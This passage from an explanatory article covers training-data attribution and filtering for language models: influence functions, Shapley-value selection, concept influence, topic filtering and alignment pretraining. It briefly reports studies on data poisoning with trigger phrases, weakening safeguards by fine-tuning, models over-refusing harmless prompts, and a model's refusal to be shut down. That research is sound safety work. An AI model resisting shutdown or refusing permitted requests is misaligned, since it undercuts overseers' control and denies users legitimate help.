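In one of the "harmful" examples, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?", and the original answer was a bluff. Rewriting the answer shows the model how to admit ignorance when asked that kind of question, whereas deleting the example only removes one bluff from a dataset that probably contains many others.

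The scores did help find good places to intervene, since rewriting random examples had a smaller effect on every model. They also worked better than several other gradient-based rankings. However, Luo and colleagues didn't compare them with asking a language model to find unanswerable questions in the dataset, which might have worked just as well. The models also became more cautious but not more accurate. They declined more questions they should have answered, and their overall accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

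The side effects were worse when the researchers tried to strengthen refusals of dangerous requests in OLMo2-7B. Rewriting the "helpful" examples raised the model's safety score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88. But its score on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 0.52 to 0.25, because it refused too many of them. Rewriting answers to encourage compliance lowered the score on the harmful prompts to 0.33 with the "helpful" examples and 0.35 with random ones, so someone trying to weaken the model's safeguards this way would gain little from influence scores.

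Deletion can fail even when the behavior has an obvious source. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid (*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, July 2026). They scored the examples with several methods, including influence functions and a language model judge, and removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%. For most habits, this reduced the behavior no more than removing random examples did. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say them less often.

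Removing the top examples weakened only one habit, refusing harmful requests. A model trained only on coding problems didn't acquire that habit, but it did show the others, though some less strongly. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned a general assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on helpful answers would bring it out. If so, most of these habits came from documents in an earlier stage of training, and filtering the fine-tuning data could not remove those documents. The experiment used about 1% of the usual fine-tuning set and trained only a small add-on to the model, so full-scale fine-tuning could behave differently.

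### Finding a known set of bad examples

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The advice made a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They then used each method to remove the 6,000 examples it ranked as most responsible for the misbehavior.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
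|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal states before and after fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Simple classifier on internal states | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Influence functions used the most GPU time of any method and did little better than chance. The judge only had to identify bad advice in each example, which is easy when the harm is visible in the text. The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used to make a model answer in German would be much harder for a judge to identify, because nothing in them looks German.

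Influence functions may perform poorly partly because of how researchers define the target. A typical influence score measures a document's effect on particular answers, so it can favor documents that share incidental words with those answers. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this by measuring influence on a concept. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in these activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Their method, Concept Influence, estimates how a training example would change the model's activity along $\mathbf{v}$ instead of the probability of a chosen answer.

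Tests of Concept Influence used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets containing misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty math. The method found the examples responsible for the behavior more reliably than ordinary influence functions. Fine-tuning on the full insecure code dataset gave an "evil" score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on just the examples with the highest influence scores raised it roughly tenfold.

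A much simpler method, the vector filter, was often competitive. It computes $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{a}(x)$, where $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the model's activations on example $x$, and needs no gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty math, where nothing in the examples resembles an evil character. In such cases, a slower estimate of influence could be worth the extra computation.

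The vector filter, which takes less compute, worked better on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which 2% to 3% of the messages are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. It also raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3, which is still low. Training on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

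### Why the highest Shapley values may not make the best dataset

A developer with a limited training budget may want to choose the best set of documents, not just remove bad ones. Picking those with the highest Shapley values can fail, even when the values are exact. In the pump repair example, the two copies of the repair chapter had values of 36.7 each and the table of part codes had 26.7. A developer who picked two documents by Shapley value would choose both copies and score 60. Either copy together with the table would score 100. A random pair would score 86.7 on average, so choosing by Shapley value is worse here than choosing at random.

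Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that this is a general problem. Without further assumptions about the utility function, no rule that uses only Shapley values can guarantee better results than a coin toss when picking which of two sets of documents would train the better model. There are far more subsets of documents, each with its own score, than there are Shapley values, so many different patterns of scores give the same values.

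Their example has three data owners who each have a Shapley value of 1/3. Each owner might cover a different third of the test, or owners 1 and 2 might both cover the same two thirds while owner 3 covers the rest. In the first case, any two owners together score 2/3. In the second, owners 1 and 2 together score 2/3, but either of them with owner 3 scores 1. It is impossible to tell from the Shapley values alone which case applies. Wang and colleagues extended the result to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

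The theorem describes the worst case, and real utility functions are often better behaved. Suppose a dataset contains $k$ good examples and some bad ones, and replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse. Wang and colleagues proved that the $k$ highest Shapley values then identify the best set of that size. The ranking is also optimal at every size if the utility has the form

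$$U(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big),$$

where each document has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ never decreases. Under this condition, a document's weight doesn't depend on which others are present, which rules out the repair assistant's overlapping chapters.

Experiments with simple classifiers supported this. On clean datasets, choosing examples by Shapley value worked slightly better or worse than choosing at random. After the researchers mislabeled many examples, it came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random sets. Shapley values are therefore more useful for removing errors than for choosing among good documents that overlap, which are very common in a large text corpus.

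### Useful text changes during training

Even a perfect record of past influence can be a poor guide to what a model should train on next. Once the repair assistant has trained on one copy of the chapter, a second copy adds nothing, while the table of part codes becomes useful.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for such changes in 18 training runs of Pythia-family models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They didn't choose a target behavior. Instead, they measured how far each training step moved the model toward its own final parameters $\theta^\star$:

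$$\text{contribution at step } t = \lVert \theta^\star - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^\star - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

They then estimated each example's share of this movement from saved copies of the model. Literary text was relatively more prominent among the top contributors early in training, and text on science and computing was more so later. Text that a finished model predicted poorly contributed most in the middle of training. The share of examples that pushed the model away from its final parameters rose from about 1% or less in the first half of training to 8–10% near the end.

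The pattern was broadly similar across model sizes and random seeds, but it may not describe what the models could do, because moving closer to the final parameters doesn't necessarily improve any particular ability. When Nishida and colleagues measured influence on text from specific subjects instead, the shift from literature to science didn't consistently appear. Their estimates were also least accurate early in training, when literature seemed to matter most. In a check on the smallest model, the estimates' correlation with exact values was about 0.6 early and 0.95 late.

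The value of a change to the data therefore depends on when the developer makes it. In their position paper, Matlin and colleagues write this value as

$$\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t),$$

the change in a measurement $f$ caused by a data change $a$, given the model's current parameters $\theta_t$, the mixture of text $w$ and the remaining training budget $B_t$. A score from a finished run has different parameters and no remaining budget, so it can't establish what the next run needs.

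### Beating a cheaper filter at the same cost

Matlin and colleagues nevertheless want attribution to guide pretraining. They argue that a list of influential documents is useful only for the run that produced it, but an explanation of why those documents helped could be useful in later runs. Suppose the most influential documents for arithmetic show every intermediate step. A developer could train a classifier that needs little compute to find worked steps in new text, without calculating more influence scores.

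They propose testing this with equal total compute. The compute for attribution has to include scoring the documents, finding the pattern, testing it and building the classifier. If this takes 1,000 GPU hours and an ordinary quality filter takes 50, the developer using the ordinary filter gets another 950 hours to train on more text or try different mixtures. Both filters have to select from documents that weren't used to find the pattern.

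In the version of the test that Matlin and colleagues suggest, researchers would look for a pattern in 10 billion tokens, then use it to select training text for a billion-parameter model from a separate pool of 20 billion tokens. Each method would get at least three training runs. Attribution would succeed only if it improved the target ability more than the best alternative did and didn't noticeably harm other abilities. If it failed for two different abilities, they would consider their position refuted at that scale. They report no new experiments, so the question is still open.

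IF-Guide hasn't passed this test either. Matlin and colleagues point out that its experiments with different model sizes reused the same selected tokens from the same corpus. The experiments therefore don't show that the pattern carries over to new text, or that it outperforms a low-compute token classifier once the compute needed to find the pattern is included.

That much computation may be manageable for a large developer. Coalson and colleagues needed 145 GPU hours to score a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model, but 7.5 with a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts. The small model's selections worked about as well. At the lower rate, scoring Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would take about 112,500 GPU hours. But the largest model they tested had 2.8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a 160-million-parameter model can choose the right tokens for one a thousand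 times its size.

### Filtering by topic and adding new text

Topic filtering doesn't require influence scores for individual documents. The developer picks a subject the model shouldn't learn about, such as the design of biological weapons, and removes every document that a classifier or keyword list connects with it. This avoids the problem of duplicates, because a good topic filter removes every page that explains the same dangerous procedure.

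*Deep Ignorance*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tests this approach. After filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, the researchers tried to undo the filter's effect by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of expert-labeled papers about biological risks. All the models improved on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but those trained on filtered data still did noticeably worse than the others. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can often remove trained refusals by fine-tuning. EleutherAI doesn't expect the filter's effect to survive fine-tuning on unlimited amounts of good data.

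According to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, Anthropic's filtering experiments reached similar conclusions, but these are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results. The breadth of the filter could matter. A narrow filter may leave enough general chemistry and biology for a capable model to work out the rest, while a broad one would remove knowledge that doctors and students need. A model that can search the web may also find what the filter removed.

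A topic filter works less well for dispositions such as rudeness or dishonesty, which can appear in text about anything. Developers can instead add text meant to shape a disposition. Doing this during pretraining is called alignment pretraining. For example, Grosse and colleagues traced a large model's refusal to be shut down partly to science fiction, so a developer could add many stories in which an AI system calmly accepts being shut down.

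The developer doesn't need document scores for this either, because it knows which stories it added and can train a comparison model without them. The comparison should use situations that don't resemble the stories, since a model could learn to write about cooperative machines without becoming more cooperative. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting random examples had little effect on some models, while rewriting the same number of well-chosen ones had a large effect. This suggests that the placement of such text can matter, at least in fine-tuning.

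### Removing rare harmful documents

The 250 poisoned documents are a hard case for all of these methods. The documents could be about anything, so a topic filter may miss them. A developer can't compute influence scores without a target behavior, and nobody can specify one before discovering the trigger phrase. Once a developer knows the phrase, a text search may find the documents with less computation than attribution. Attribution is most useful when someone has noticed the behavior but can't tell from the text which documents caused it.

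Targeted removal also has to be thorough. Suppose a behavior requires 250 documents, and a method finds 71% of them, as influence functions did in Rosser and Lee's test. If the corpus contains 300 such documents, the method leaves 87, too few to sustain the behavior, but if it contains 2,000, the method leaves 580, which is more than enough. The test also let each method discard half of the dataset, and influence functions discarded 1,751 harmless conversations along with the bad advice, an error rate no developer would accept in pretraining.

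A broad filter's mistakes matter less if harmless documents are easy to replace. Wrongly removing 1% of a corpus of ten million documents would discard 100,000 of them but hardly affect a model's general writing ability. But the pump manual might be among the discarded documents, especially if the filter rejects unusual text, because rare useful documents and rare harmful ones can both look unlike everything else.

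The better choice therefore depends on the harm. For dangerous knowledge that many documents could supply, a broad topic filter makes more sense, because targeted removal would leave substitutes behind. For a strange habit with no obvious topic, a developer could first use a fast classifier or a language model to narrow millions of documents down to a few thousand. The developer could then score those for influence, inspect them in groups and retrain a small model without each suspicious group. Coalson and colleagues suggest a similar first step to make their method practical on larger corpora. This first filter has to keep borderline documents, because attribution can't find a document the filter has discarded.
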